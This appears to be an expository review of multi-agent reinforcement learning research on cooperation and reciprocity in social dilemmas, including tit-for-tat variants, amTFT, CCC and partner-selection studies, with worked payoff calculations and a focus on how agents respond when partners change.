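
In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, the team changes only between episodes. The learning algorithm controls several members of the team, and the number it controls varies, as do the other teammates. For example, a warehouse might combine robots from two companies.

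A small game from the same paper illustrates why controlling several agents differs from controlling one. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and they win if exactly one of them chooses 1. Each uncontrolled player chooses 1 with probability 1/3. A single controlled agent with two such teammates wins 4/9 of the time, whichever number it chooses. Two controlled agents can win 2/3 of the time if one always chooses 1 and the other always chooses 0, because they then win whenever the third player chooses 0.

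If an uncontrolled player replaced one of the pair halfway through, the winning rate would fall from 2/3 to 4/9. Even an informed agent could do no better, so this drop isn't a collapse in cooperation.

The paper's own method, POAM, gives each controlled agent an encoder that summarises the episode so far in a vector describing the team. The encoder learns by predicting what the other agents observe and do, and the policy takes the vector as an input. POAM usually learned faster and reached higher returns than the alternatives in StarCraft and simpler movement games, and it also did better with teammates it had not trained with. But everything the encoder summarised in an episode came from the current team, so these results don't show how POAM would respond if a teammate were replaced partway through.

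Fastap's comparison suggests how misleading such results can be. LIAM, whose encoder learns from the same kind of prediction as POAM's, lost 30% of its return when teammates changed every 5–8 steps. ODITS, designed for new teammates in each episode, came within 0.005 of Fastap when teammates stayed the same but fell 0.210 behind when they changed during the episode.

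## Agents that switch between a cooperative and a punishing policy

Fastap's teammates shared its reward, so it never had to protect itself from them. In a social dilemma, an agent has to stop cooperating when a defector arrives and start again when a cooperator does. One approach is to train a cooperative policy and a punishing policy separately, then add a rule for switching between them. Another is to train a single policy to reciprocate, cooperating more with partners who cooperate. A switching rule can respond to a new partner without further training, but it can also punish a cooperative partner by mistake, and some rules make that mistake hard to undo.

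### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Tit-for-tat is the simplest rule for switching between cooperation and punishment. Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, cooperate until A defects by accident in round 10.

| Round | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | cooperates | defects (mistake) | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| **B** | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

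Each player now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. The alternation continues until one of them makes another mistake. In round 12, for example, A means to defect and B means to cooperate. If A cooperates by mistake, the pair returns to steady cooperation. If B defects by mistake, both keep defecting until another mistake restarts the alternation.

Any mistake ends mutual cooperation or mutual defection, but only one of the two possible mistakes leads from alternation to each of them. If mistakes are rare, the pair therefore spends half its time alternating and a quarter in each of the other two patterns. The long-run average is

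¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry notes that this average is the same for any error rate between zero and one half, and that it equals the average for two players who choose at random. A lower error rate only delays the decline. If each player errs in 1% of its moves, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average.

### How much to forgive

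Generous tit-for-tat ends these feuds sooner by cooperating with probability g after the partner defects. If g is too high, though, defecting becomes profitable.

Suppose the partner defects once and then cooperates again. It gains 5 − 3 = 2 points in the first round. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − g, which costs the partner 3 points. The defection doesn't pay as long as

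3(1 − g) ≥ 2, or g ≤ 1/3

A partner that always defects averages 5g + (1 − g) = 1 + 4g points a round. This must not exceed the 3 points it would get by cooperating, so g can be at most 1/2. The first limit, 1/3, is stricter, so it is the most generous safe value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the general formula to Molander (1985). The encyclopedia gives a value of 25% for these payoffs, but the formula it prints gives 1/3.

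With g = 1/3, an accidental defection between two generous players leads to an average of two retaliations before one of them forgives. Against a constant defector, the generous player earns two thirds of a point per round instead of 1 point. In the 100-round game where a constant defector replaces a tit-for-tat player after round 50, the generous player would earn about 33 points in the second half, compared with 49 for a strict tit-for-tat player.

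Both rules require the agent to see the partner's last move correctly and to tell whether it was cooperative. Generosity also depends on mistakes being fairly rare, because the best response to a partner whose moves are nearly random is to always defect.

People seem to do well with similar rules. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which their intended moves were sometimes reversed. When the payoffs could support cooperation, players with successful strategies did not retaliate after a first defection, and many tried to return to cooperation after punishing the other player.

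### Keeping a running debt

In the Coin Game, an agent can't reciprocate by copying its partner's last move, because a step to the left is neither cooperation nor defection in itself. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) solves this problem with approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which measures how much the partner gains from each of its moves.

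They first train two pairs of policies in self-play. In one pair, each policy learns from its own player's reward, and both end up defecting. In the other, both policies learn from the sum of the two players' rewards and end up cooperating.

During a game, amTFT starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever the partner takes an action b, the agent compares it with b_C, the action that the cooperative policy would have taken in the partner's place:

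debit = Q(s, b) − Q(s, b_C)

Here Q is the total reward the partner can expect if both players cooperate from the next step onwards. The agent estimates the difference by simulating one batch of copies of the game in which the partner takes action b and another in which it takes b_C, then subtracting the partner's average reward in the second batch from that in the first. If the two actions are the same, the debit is zero.

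The agent adds each debit to a running debt. When the debt exceeds a threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for k steps. It chooses k so that the partner loses more from the punishment than the debt multiplied by a safety factor greater than 1. It then resets the debt to zero and cooperates again, whatever the partner did during those k steps.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator and gets 2 points less from each round of mutual defection than from mutual cooperation. If the threshold is zero and the safety factor is 1.5, the punishment must reduce the partner's score by more than 3 points, so it lasts two rounds. A constant defector then exploits the agent in one round out of three, and the agent averages two thirds of a point per round, the same as generous tit-for-tat. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising the safety factor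 after each punishment, which would make exploitation rarer over time.

They tested amTFT in the Coin Game. The table shows the average reward per game for the agent in each row. "Grim" also starts with the cooperative policy, but defects for the rest of the game as soon as the partner takes any action that this policy would not have taken.

| Agent | With a cooperator | With a defector | With amTFT |
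|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Defector | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |
| Grim | 109 | 2 | 33 |

A partner of amTFT earns more by cooperating (65) than by defecting (32). Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained an agent from scratch with a fixed amTFT partner, and the agent learned to cooperate. In the tournament, every partner kept the same policy for the whole game, so the results don't show how amTFT responds when a partner is replaced.

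### When cooperation looks like defection

When paired with a cooperator, Grim earned as much as an agent that always defects, so it must have begun defecting almost immediately. A player can take many harmless routes to a coin, but Grim treats every unexpected step as defection. amTFT avoids this because taking a different route to the same coin gains the partner nothing, so the debit is zero on average.

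An unfamiliar but harmless move adds zero to the debt only on average, because a finite number of simulations gives a noisy estimate. If each estimate is off by 0.2 points in a random direction, the errors typically add up to about 2 points after 100 such moves, and in a long enough game they will exceed any fixed threshold. The debt also doesn't fade with time, so a few accidents hundreds of steps apart can together trigger a punishment.

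The agent could use a trained network instead of simulations, but the network's estimates may be consistently wrong. An overestimate of 0.01 points per step adds up to 5 points in a 500-step game, as much as a partner gains by stealing five coins. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that cooperative policies never take the other player's coins, so a network trained only on games between such policies may be inaccurate for the moves it is meant to evaluate. They had to train it further on games that included defecting and random moves, and it still performed worse than simulation.

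A partner may also cooperate in a way that changes how much each player earns. amTFT assumes that cooperative policies are interchangeable, meaning that any two work together and divide the rewards in the same way. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies games where this is false. In the simplest one, two players choose B or S. They earn 4 and 1 if both choose B, 2 and 2 if both choose S, and nothing if they choose differently. B gives the highest total, while S gives the most to the worse-off player. An agent trained for the highest total and one trained for fairness would therefore both earn nothing, even though each was trained to cooperate.

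In their second game, a version of the Coin Game, such a disagreement can lead to punishment. Both players must step on some coins together to collect them, while only one player can take each of the others. The players' combined reward is highest if they always take the shared coins, but one player benefits more from these than the other. Under a fairer arrangement, the disadvantaged player sometimes takes a coin for itself. An amTFT agent trained to maximize the combined reward would count the partner's gain from that coin as a debit and could punish the partner for following a reasonable norm.

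Stastny and colleagues found that agents trained separately on different ideas of fairness failed to cooperate in these games. The partner changed between training and testing, not during play. As a remedy, they had the agent check, before punishing, whether the partner's behaviour fit another acceptable norm. This significantly increased cooperation, but it also lets a selfish partner insist on whichever acceptable norm favours it.

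### Judging the partner by one's own reward

amTFT has to see the partner's actions and simulate their consequences. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, propose a method that needs neither during play. The agent cooperates as long as its own total reward stays above a threshold and otherwise defects. They compare this method, CCC, with amTFT, which they had first described earlier the same year.

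CCC uses the same two kinds of trained policy. It sets the threshold from simulated games, some between two cooperators and others between a cooperator and a defector:

threshold at step t = (1 − α) × (a low percentile of the agent's total reward with a cooperator) + α × (its average total reward with a defector)

The slack α sets how lenient the agent is. The agent can calculate the thresholds before it meets its partner.

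Peysakhovich and Lerer tested CCC in Fishery, where two players catch fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point, but they mature as they swim across and are then worth 3 to the other player. A cooperator leaves the young fish for its partner. The researchers used the 10th percentile and α = 0.05. CCC kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped leaving fish for defectors. The partners came from separate training runs but did not change during a game.

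A low reward is only indirect evidence of defection. In Fishery, few fish may appear by chance, or the game may start with few fish near the agent. The partner may also have learned a slightly different cooperative policy. Peysakhovich and Lerer use the percentile and the slack to allow for all three possibilities. Without the slack, the reward would still be below the 10th percentile at any given step in about one in ten games between cooperators.

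Bad luck is most likely to trigger punishment early in play. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation earns the agent 3 points a round with a cooperator and 0 with a defector. With α = 0.05 and no randomness, the threshold is therefore 2.85 points per round. If an otherwise cooperative partner defects by accident in round 1, the agent has 0 points, which is below the threshold of 2.85, so it starts punishing. After the same accident in round 50, the agent has 147 points against a threshold of 142.5 and keeps cooperating.

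The same surplus delays the agent's response when a defector takes over. After 50 rounds of mutual cooperation, the agent has 150 points, and it cooperates with the defector for three rounds before its total falls below the threshold. With α = 0.5, the threshold would be 1.5 points per round, and the agent would keep cooperating until the end of the 100-round game.

Luck had a larger effect in a version of the video game Pong. When a player scores, they gain 1 point and the opponent loses 2, so two cooperators gently hit the ball back and forth. In the risky version, the opponent instead has a 10% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss is the same, but most of a defector's goals do no visible harm. After conceding ten goals, the agent still has a 35% chance of having lost nothing. The table shows the agent's average reward when it plays with a copy of itself,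 and how much more its partner earns by always cooperating than by always defecting.

| Game | Method | Reward with itself | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Pong | CCC | 0 | 3.3 |
| Standard Pong | amTFT | −1.6 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong | CCC | −0.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong | amTFT | −3.6 | 2.5 |

In the risky game, a partner scores more by defecting against CCC than by cooperating. Cooperation is still the better choice against amTFT, which considers what the partner's action was likely to cause. But amTFT paired with a copy of itself does worse in the risky game than in the standard one, perhaps because random losses of 20 points make its simulated estimates noisier and cause more false alarms. These games lasted 1,000 steps, while CCC's guarantees apply only in the long run and assume that the average reward of two policies eventually stops depending on where the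 game started.

### How long a new partner pays for the old one

None of these rules keeps separate records for different partners, so a newcomer can be punished for what its predecessor did. Suppose a constant defector plays the first 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and a new partner then replaces it. The table shows how many rounds pass after the replacement before steady mutual cooperation begins, with the settings from the earlier examples and no mistakes.

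| Agent | New partner always cooperates | New partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | Never |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | 0.67 on average | 4 on average |
| amTFT (threshold 0) | 1 | Never |
| CCC (α = 0.05) | 44 | Never |

Strict tit-for-tat responds to the old partner's last defection by defecting against the new partner. If the new partner also plays tit-for-tat, this has the same effect as an accidental defection, and the two take turns defecting for the rest of the game.

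amTFT still has one round of punishment left when the partner changes. A tit-for-tat newcomer retaliates in round 52, just as amTFT returns to cooperation. amTFT counts this as a new defection, punishes it for two rounds, and receives another retaliation when it next cooperates. With a threshold of 2 points instead of zero, the first retaliation wouldn't trigger another punishment, and the pair would cooperate from round 56. So a lenient threshold does more than absorb estimation error. It also keeps a punishment from starting a feud with a partner that reciprocates.

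CCC is the slowest to resume cooperating because its total includes everything since the start of the game. After 50 rounds it has 49 points, 93.5 below the threshold. If the new partner always cooperates, CCC exploits it for 5 points a round while the threshold rises by 2.85, so closing the gap takes 44 rounds. If the new partner plays tit-for-tat, it cooperates only once before it retaliates. Both players then earn 1 point a round, and CCC's total keeps falling further below the threshold.

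Peysakhovich and Lerer note that a partner can speed up CCC's return to cooperation by giving it extra reward, which they call "giving flowers to apologize". A new partner would have to do this to make up for its predecessor's defection. CCC could instead use only recent rewards, but it would then have less evidence to distinguish bad luck from defection.

### Detecting how cooperative the partner is

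Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, tested an agent with partners that did change during the interaction. Their agent can also cooperate to intermediate degrees. It mixes the action probabilities of a cooperative policy π_c and a defecting policy π_d:

π_w = w π_c + (1 − w) π_d

where w, the degree of cooperation, runs from 0 to 1. A recurrent network estimates the partner's degree from recent observations of the game. The researchers trained it on recorded games, labelled 1 if the partner had used its cooperative policy and 0 if it had used its defecting policy. It also ranked partners that mixed the two policies in roughly the right order.

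The agent smooths these estimates over time:

new degree = (1 − α) × old degree + α × latest estimate

The agent then cooperates at a level slightly above the smoothed value. This bonus lets two agents escape mutual defection. With a bonus of 0.05 and no smoothing, two agents that start at 0 each play at 0.05, see the other do the same, and move up to 0.10. They reach full cooperation after 20 such steps, whereas two tit-for-tat players that start by defecting never do. Against a constant defector, the agent stays at 0.05. In Wang and colleagues' tests, pairs that started by defecting reached full cooperation.

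The experiments used two games, Apple-Pear and a version of Gathering, the apple game from Leibo and colleagues. In Apple-Pear, one player prefers apples and the other prefers pears. A player earns 1 point for its favourite fruit and 0.5 for the other, and loses 0.01 for each step. Cooperators take only their favourite fruit. In this version of Gathering, players can fire a beam, and two hits remove a player for 20 frames. Defectors fire the beam often, which is the main signal the detector uses.

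In the switching tests, the partner alternated between its fully cooperative and fully defecting policies without telling the agent. In the examples that Wang and colleagues discuss, it switched every 110 episodes in Apple-Pear and every 300 steps in Gathering, according to the figure captions. The Apple-Pear switches therefore fell between episodes. The running text gives the Gathering interval in episodes, but all the Gathering captions give it in steps. Training episodes in Gathering lasted at most 100 steps. If the test episodes were equally long, switches every 300 steps would also fall between episodes. They would fall within an episode only if play was continuous.

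In both games, the agent earned more than one that always cooperated, and the two players together earned more than when the agent always defected. The detector had trained on the same two policies the partner alternated between, so the test measures how well the agent detects a return to familiar behaviour rather than how well it assesses an unfamiliar partner.

Detection became less accurate as the partner switched more often. Wang and colleagues varied the interval between switches from 50 to 200 episodes in Apple-Pear and from 100 to 500 steps in Gathering. They explain that the agent needs time to recognise a change, and the partner may have changed again by the time the agent responds.

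The settings for Gathering explain the long delay. The agent used α = 0.02, so even if the detector recognised a new cooperator immediately, the agent would need about 34 steps to get halfway from defection to cooperation and about 114 steps to get 90% of the way. The detector also uses the last 50 states, some of which come from before the switch. With a switch every 100 steps, the agent would hardly have time to finish adjusting. It is as slow to stop cooperating with a new defector as it is to resume cooperating with a returning cooperator. In Apple-Pear, α was 1, so the agent relied entirely on the latest estimate.

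The partner in these tests switched policies on a fixed schedule, whatever the agent did. In both games, a player earns more by defecting whichever policy its partner uses, so an informed agent interested only in its own reward would have defected throughout. Wang and colleagues aimed for cooperation without exploitation instead of a best response. Returning to cooperation helps the partner and raises the joint reward, but the agent itself would benefit only if the partner responded to how it was treated.

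## Reciprocity learned from reward and its treatment of new partners

The switching agents follow rules that people wrote, but an agent can also learn to reciprocate if its training rewards it for cooperating more with partners that cooperate. This could help in games where nobody can write down in advance what cooperation looks like. But the agent learns from its training partners, so only testing it with a different partner can show how it treats one.

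### Matching a partner's effect on others

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained two kinds of agent together. "Innovators" learn only from their own reward. "Imitators" also receive an extra reward for being as "nice" to others as the innovator is:

extra reward = −(N_imitator − N_innovator)²

N measures how much an agent's recent actions have helped or harmed others. An imitator's extra reward is highest, at zero, when its N equals the innovator's, so it loses reward by being either more or less generous than the innovator. An innovator that harms others is soon harmed in return, which gives it a selfish reason to behave well.

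In one version, the researchers chose what N counts. In the Coin Game it counts stolen coins, in Cleanup it counts cleared waste, and in Harvest it depends on how many other apples surround each apple an agent picks. In the other version, a network learns to estimate the niceness of each action:

n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the total reward the imitator can expect when the innovator is in state s, and Q(s, a) is the total reward the imitator can expect once the innovator has taken action a in that state. The difference is the effect of the innovator's action on the imitator. N is the sum of these effects, each multiplied by 0.95 for every step since the action, so an action counts half as much after about 14 steps.

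Over 100 games of Coins, the network gave an average score of −0.35 to taking the other player's coin and almost zero to every other kind of action. A player loses 2 points when its coin is taken, but V already includes the chance of that happening. If an innovator standing next to the other player's coin takes it 80% of the time, V is already 1.6 points lower, so taking the coin scores only −0.4. The measure therefore compares an action with what the innovator usually does.

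The imitator evaluates its own actions with the same network, which requires both players to have the same actions and payoffs. The network is also trained only on the innovator's actions, so it can't evaluate actions that the innovator almost never takes. Eccles and colleagues therefore penalise imitators for such actions.

### Do imitators follow a partner that changes?

In the two-player Coin Game, an innovator and an imitator earned more together than two selfish agents and more often collected coins of their own colour. The pair cooperated less than amTFT, the switching agent that tracks a running debt. Eccles and colleagues think this is because amTFT switches between two very different policies, so a learning partner can easily see the consequences of defecting.

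The five-player games had one innovator and four imitators. In a typical game of Cleanup, the innovator regularly went to clear waste and several imitators joined it. The group collected far more apples than five selfish agents. In Harvest, the researchers measured how far into the episode the average apple was picked. A steady harvest scores 0.5. Selfish agents scored 0.1 because they stripped the trees early. Groups with imitators also overharvested at first but recovered later in training.

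In Cleanup, the evidence that imitators follow the innovator is much stronger with the hand-written measure of niceness than with the learned one. Eccles and colleagues trained another network to predict every agent's next actions from recorded games, then measured how much information this network carried from one agent to another. Between selfish agents, the average was 0.27. From innovator to imitator, it was 0.97 with the hand-written measure but only 0.35 with the learned one. In the other directions, it was between 0.21 and 0.30.

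These numbers come from games in which the innovator behaved as usual. Eccles and colleagues report no test that changed the innovator's behaviour while the imitators' weights stayed fixed. In the closest experiment, several copies of a trained innovator played Cleanup together without imitators and kept learning. They soon cleaned less and earned less, so the innovator's cooperation depended on having partners that reciprocated. But this experiment changed the partners between two phases of training, not during play, and it tested the innovators, not the imitators.

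A direct test would pair trained imitators with an innovator that stops cleaning halfway through an episode. If the imitators also stopped, they would be responding to its behaviour. If they kept cleaning, they might have learned to clean whenever the river is dirty. They might also keep cleaning because the innovator cleaned regularly by the end of training, which gave them little recent practice with one that didn't.

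### Random preferences instead of scripted partners

An agent that trains with both cooperators and defectors has a reason to tell them apart. But selfish agents that learn together usually all end up defecting, so they don't get this mix of partners. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, created the mix by changing the agents' rewards from one training game to the next.

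In some games each agent receives only its own points. In others it receives a random mixture, such as 60% of its own points and 40% of its partner's. Baker's prisoner's dilemma pays 2 points each for mutual cooperation and nothing for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and its victim loses 2. Whatever the partner does, cooperating costs the agent 2 points and gives the partner 4. If w is the share of the agent's reward that comes from its partner's points, cooperating pays immediately when

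4w > 2(1 − w), or w > 1/3

With Baker's way of drawing the shares, two players share rewards in half of all games, and w is above one third in three quarters of those. An agent therefore has an immediate reason to cooperate in about 38% of its games.

Each agent receives a noisy reading of these shares and is told how noisy it is. The noise level varies separately for each agent. An agent with a poor reading has to infer from its partner's moves whether cooperation will be worthwhile.

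When both agents received the same noisy reading, they learned to defect. When their readings differed but were equally noisy, they learned to cooperate, but often kept cooperating even with a partner that always defected. Reciprocity was much more stable when agents sometimes trained with older versions of each other.

For testing, Baker removed the reward sharing and the noise. The agents cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more often against a partner that always defects than against one that always cooperates. These two partners were new to the agents but kept the same policy for all ten rounds, so the partner changed only between training and testing.

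### Remembering several partners at once

Baker also trained groups of three in which a random pair played each round while the third agent watched. An agent's partner therefore often changed within an episode. Each agent had an identifying label that the others could see, so a network could learn to keep a separate record for each partner. The switching rules that mix old and new partners cannot keep separate records.

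In one test, the trained agent only watched the other players until the last round, then played against one that always cooperated or always defected. It usually treated this partner the way the partner had treated others. Agents trained without noise, or only on their own rewards, did not learn to do this.

In a harder test, two trained agents played each other for a few rounds. The second agent then played a constant defector while the first watched, and finally the first played both. The first agent should have cooperated with its old partner and defected against the defector. It did cooperate more often with its old partner, by up to 60% in some runs, but Baker describes the result as far from perfect. One possible reason is that the first agent had just seen its old partner defect in retaliation against the defector. To cooperate with its old partner anyway, it had to recognise that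 the defection was a punishment.

None of these partners changed its policy while keeping the same label. An agent that identifies partners by label might adjust quickly to a new partner but slowly to a familiar one that starts to defect.

Baker's method also raised the group's reward in Cleanup and Harvest. The noise made no difference in these games, and Baker reports only the total reward, with no test against a defector. The agents may therefore have learned to cooperate with everyone.

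### Seeing the game from the partner's side

Eccles and colleagues' niceness network learns from the imitator's own reward. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, a preprint from October 2026, also use only the agent's own reward, but they use it to estimate how the partner is doing. Their agent predicts how its partner will respond to each action it might take. It then swaps the two roles and asks what it would earn in the partner's place:

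cooperative value = Q(agent's action, partner's action) + α × Q(partner's predicted action, agent's action)

In both terms, Q is the agent's own value estimate, and its first argument is the action of whoever is in the agent's position. In the prisoner's dilemma used, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round with a partner that will cooperate whatever the agent does, cooperation is worth 3 + 3α and defection 4 + 0α, so the agent prefers to cooperate if α is above one third.

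A minus sign in place of the plus gives a second policy that tries to lower the partner's reward. The agent switches between the two policies by keeping a debt, as amTFT does:

G ← max(0, G + δ)

Here δ is the value the agent would expect if its partner followed the agent's own cooperative policy, minus the value it expects after the partner's actual move. When G passes a threshold, the agent punishes its partner as amTFT does, but for a fixed number of steps.

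Morri and colleagues first tested an agent that always used its cooperative policy. Its partner, which learned with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, exploited it. They then added the switch. The table shows average rewards in three repeated games. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2.

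| Game | Always-cooperative agent | Its PPO partner | Two PPO agents, joint reward | Switching agent and PPO, joint reward | Highest possible joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.7 | 3.7 | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 4.9 | 8.5 | 14 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the joint reward is only 4 when one player exploits the other, so 5.99 means both cooperated nearly all the time. The switching agent learned both of its policies while it played with PPO. With policies trained beforehand, it reached 19.3 in the Traveler's Dilemma.

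The switch helped less in a small two-player version of Cleanup, where agents can temporarily disable each other with a zap. The joint reward was 14 for two PPO agents, 18 with the always-cooperative agent and 16 with the switching agent, though these averages varied by 2 to 5 points. The switching agent zapped often, and a disabled partner can't clean the river.

The debt rule could work well when a partner is replaced. Unlike in CCC, a long period of cooperation doesn't build up credit that delays the response to a new defector, because G can't fall below zero. A new cooperator would inherit at most the rest of one punishment and a debt below the threshold. But if the newcomer retaliates, a feud could start, as with amTFT. Morri and colleagues didn't test any of this. The agent's partner kept learning throughout but was never replaced, so the results show that the agent can teach one partner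 to cooperate, not that it can adjust to another.

### When replacement makes defection the best choice

If partners change very often, even an agent that knows this may do best to defect. An example is the earlier prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but with a stranger replacing the partner with probability h after each round. The stranger knows nothing about how the agent behaved before.

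Suppose each partner cooperates until the agent defects, and then defects for as long as it stays. By defecting once, the agent gains 2 points immediately (5 instead of 3). It then loses 2 points (1 instead of 3) in every later round with that partner. The next round counts for γ times as much as the current one, and the partner is still there with probability 1 − h. With d = γ(1 − h), the expected loss is

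2d + 2d² + 2d³ + … = 2d / (1 − d)

This is at least as large as the gain of 2 points only if

γ(1 − h) ≥ 0.5

No punishment can be harsher, because the agent can always earn 1 point a round by defecting. So the threat of punishment can't sustain cooperation if γ(1 − h) is below 0.5. Tit-for-tat punishes less, so it needs γ(1 − h) to be at least two thirds, as found earlier. The table shows how often partners can be replaced before defection becomes the better choice.

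| Discount factor γ | Highest h, partner never forgives | Highest h, partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1/6 (16.7%) | Defection pays even at h = 0 |
| 0.9 | 44.4% | 25.9% |
| 0.99 | 49.5% | 32.7% |

With γ = 0.6 and h = 10%, an agent that defects once gains 2 points but loses about 2.35 in later rounds, so it ends up worse off. When h rises to 30%, the later loss falls to about 1.45 points, and defecting becomes worthwhile.

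The end of a game affects this calculation in the same way as the loss of a partner, because in both cases the agent loses the future rewards that made cooperation worthwhile. Baker ended training games with a probability of 10% after each round and notes that this is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9.

The threshold doesn't depend on how new partners behave if they treat the agent the same whatever it did to earlier partners. This is because the agent will meet them whether or not it defects. If new partners know the agent's record, they can continue the punishment, and cooperation can survive more frequent changes of partner.

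Above the threshold, an informed agent would defect too, so a fall in cooperation there is not a collapse in the sense used so far. An experiment with frequent replacements in a social dilemma can distinguish a collapse from informed defection only if its replacement rate is low enough for cooperation to be worthwhile. Even then, selfish learners often don't learn to cooperate.

Random rewiring, which pairs players at random each round, is the extreme case. With 20 players, the chance of keeping the same partner in the next round is 1 in 19, so γ(1 − h) is only about 0.05 even for an agent that values later rounds as much as the current one. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, describe a 2020 study by Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi in which agents learned to cooperate when they could choose partners based on each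 candidate's last move. When random rewiring replaced this choice, defection quickly became widespread. Leung and Turrini also found widespread defection under random matching in their own simulations.

### Learning when to leave

Leung and Turrini then let the agents decide when to change partners within an episode. Twenty agents play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Before each round, either member of a pair can end the partnership, and the game randomly pairs all agents without a partner.

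These agents use ordinary Q-learning and store their values in a small table, not a deep network. Their only input is the current partner's last move, which a new partner will have made against somebody else.

The agents first learned to defect. They then learned which partners to keep, and many adopted a rule called Out-for-Tat, under which an agent stays with a cooperator and leaves a defector. Cooperation spread only after that. After 100,000 episodes, nearly 80% of agents cooperated, and in longer runs the rate settled at about 85%. The share of agents changing partners fell to about 20%, and late in training the agents that always defected made most of the decisions to leave.

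According to Leung and Turrini, Out-for-Tat is easier to learn than tit-for-tat because an agent loses nothing by leaving a defector. Leaving also stops the defector from gaining more easy points from that agent. As cooperators stay together, defectors make up a growing share of the agents still looking for partners, so exploiting a cooperator and moving on becomes less profitable.

A new partner that can see an agent's last move can also continue a punishment. A tit-for-tat player, for example, will defect immediately against an agent that has just defected. But the last move doesn't show why the agent made it, so an agent that has just retaliated against a defector looks the same to its next partner as one that has just exploited a cooperator.

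In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, by Leung, Turrini and colleagues, agents had to gather such records themselves. Thirty agents used deep Q-networks to choose partners and small tables to choose their moves. When they remembered only how others had treated them, exploitation became the most common outcome. When one randomly chosen agent also watched each game and remembered both players' moves, over 90% of interactions ended in mutual cooperation. Most agents still knew nothing about most games, so cooperation didn't require everyone to know a defector's reputation.

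The option to leave a partner may not be enough for deep networks to learn cooperation from scratch. Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two deep Q-learners that could cut and restore their connection but never got another partner, and earned nothing while disconnected. When both agents learned all their behaviour, they didn't learn to cooperate, even if they could disconnect at every step.

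Cooperation did develop when Ueshima and colleagues fixed one agent's moves. When that agent played tit-for-tat, cooperation could develop even if the agents had no option to disconnect. When it always cooperated, its partner exploited it unless the two could disconnect at every step. Cooperation did not develop when the researchers fixed only the rule for disconnecting, so that one agent always avoided defectors.

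Their results are compatible with Leung and Turrini's. In a population of 20, a few cooperators can find each other by chance and stay together, and the others can then learn from them, which isn't possible with only two agents.

### Defecting against every new partner

*Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) removed the visible record, so its 20 agents know nothing about a new partner before the first round. They can leave a partner after any round, and they can learn one way to play the first round of a partnership and another for all later rounds. Like Leung and Turrini's agents, they store their values in tables.

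The agents learned to defect against every new partner. Most then stayed for another round, and from then on they mainly cooperated unconditionally or played tit-for-tat, and they left partners that defected. After 5 million episodes, about 75% of outcomes were mutual cooperation. When partners were matched at random, the agents quickly learned to always defect, as the replacement threshold predicts.

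Russell and colleagues call the initial defection a "hazing period", a term from earlier theoretical work. The hazing period deters players from exploiting a partner and moving on. For example, suppose that all other players defect for a fixed number of rounds with a new partner and then cooperate. An agent can stay with one partner and cooperate after this period, or it can exploit each partner once, as soon as the partner starts cooperating, and then leave. The table shows the agent's points over 20 rounds if it can always find another such partner.

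| Rounds of initial defection | Stays and cooperates | Exploits once, then leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 |
| 1 | 58 | 60 |
| 2 | 56 | 44 |

Without initial defection, the exploiter earns 5 points every round. One round of initial defection removes nearly all of the exploiter's advantage, and two rounds make exploitation clearly worse. In Russell and colleagues' population, one round may have been enough because stable pairs of cooperators were no longer looking for partners, so an exploiter that left its partner would mostly have met other defectors.

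The initial defection also lowers the overall rate of cooperation. Late in training, about a quarter of agents still changed partners each round. If nearly all of them defected in their first round with a new partner, mutual cooperation could not have exceeded about 75%. The pairs that stayed together may therefore have cooperated almost all the time.

Russell and colleagues also let agents learn separate behaviour for the first, second and later rounds. The agents then mostly defected in the first two rounds, and mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after 10 million episodes. The researchers attribute this to learning being harder when agents have more strategies and switch partners often. The extra round of defection in each partnership must also lower the cooperation rate.

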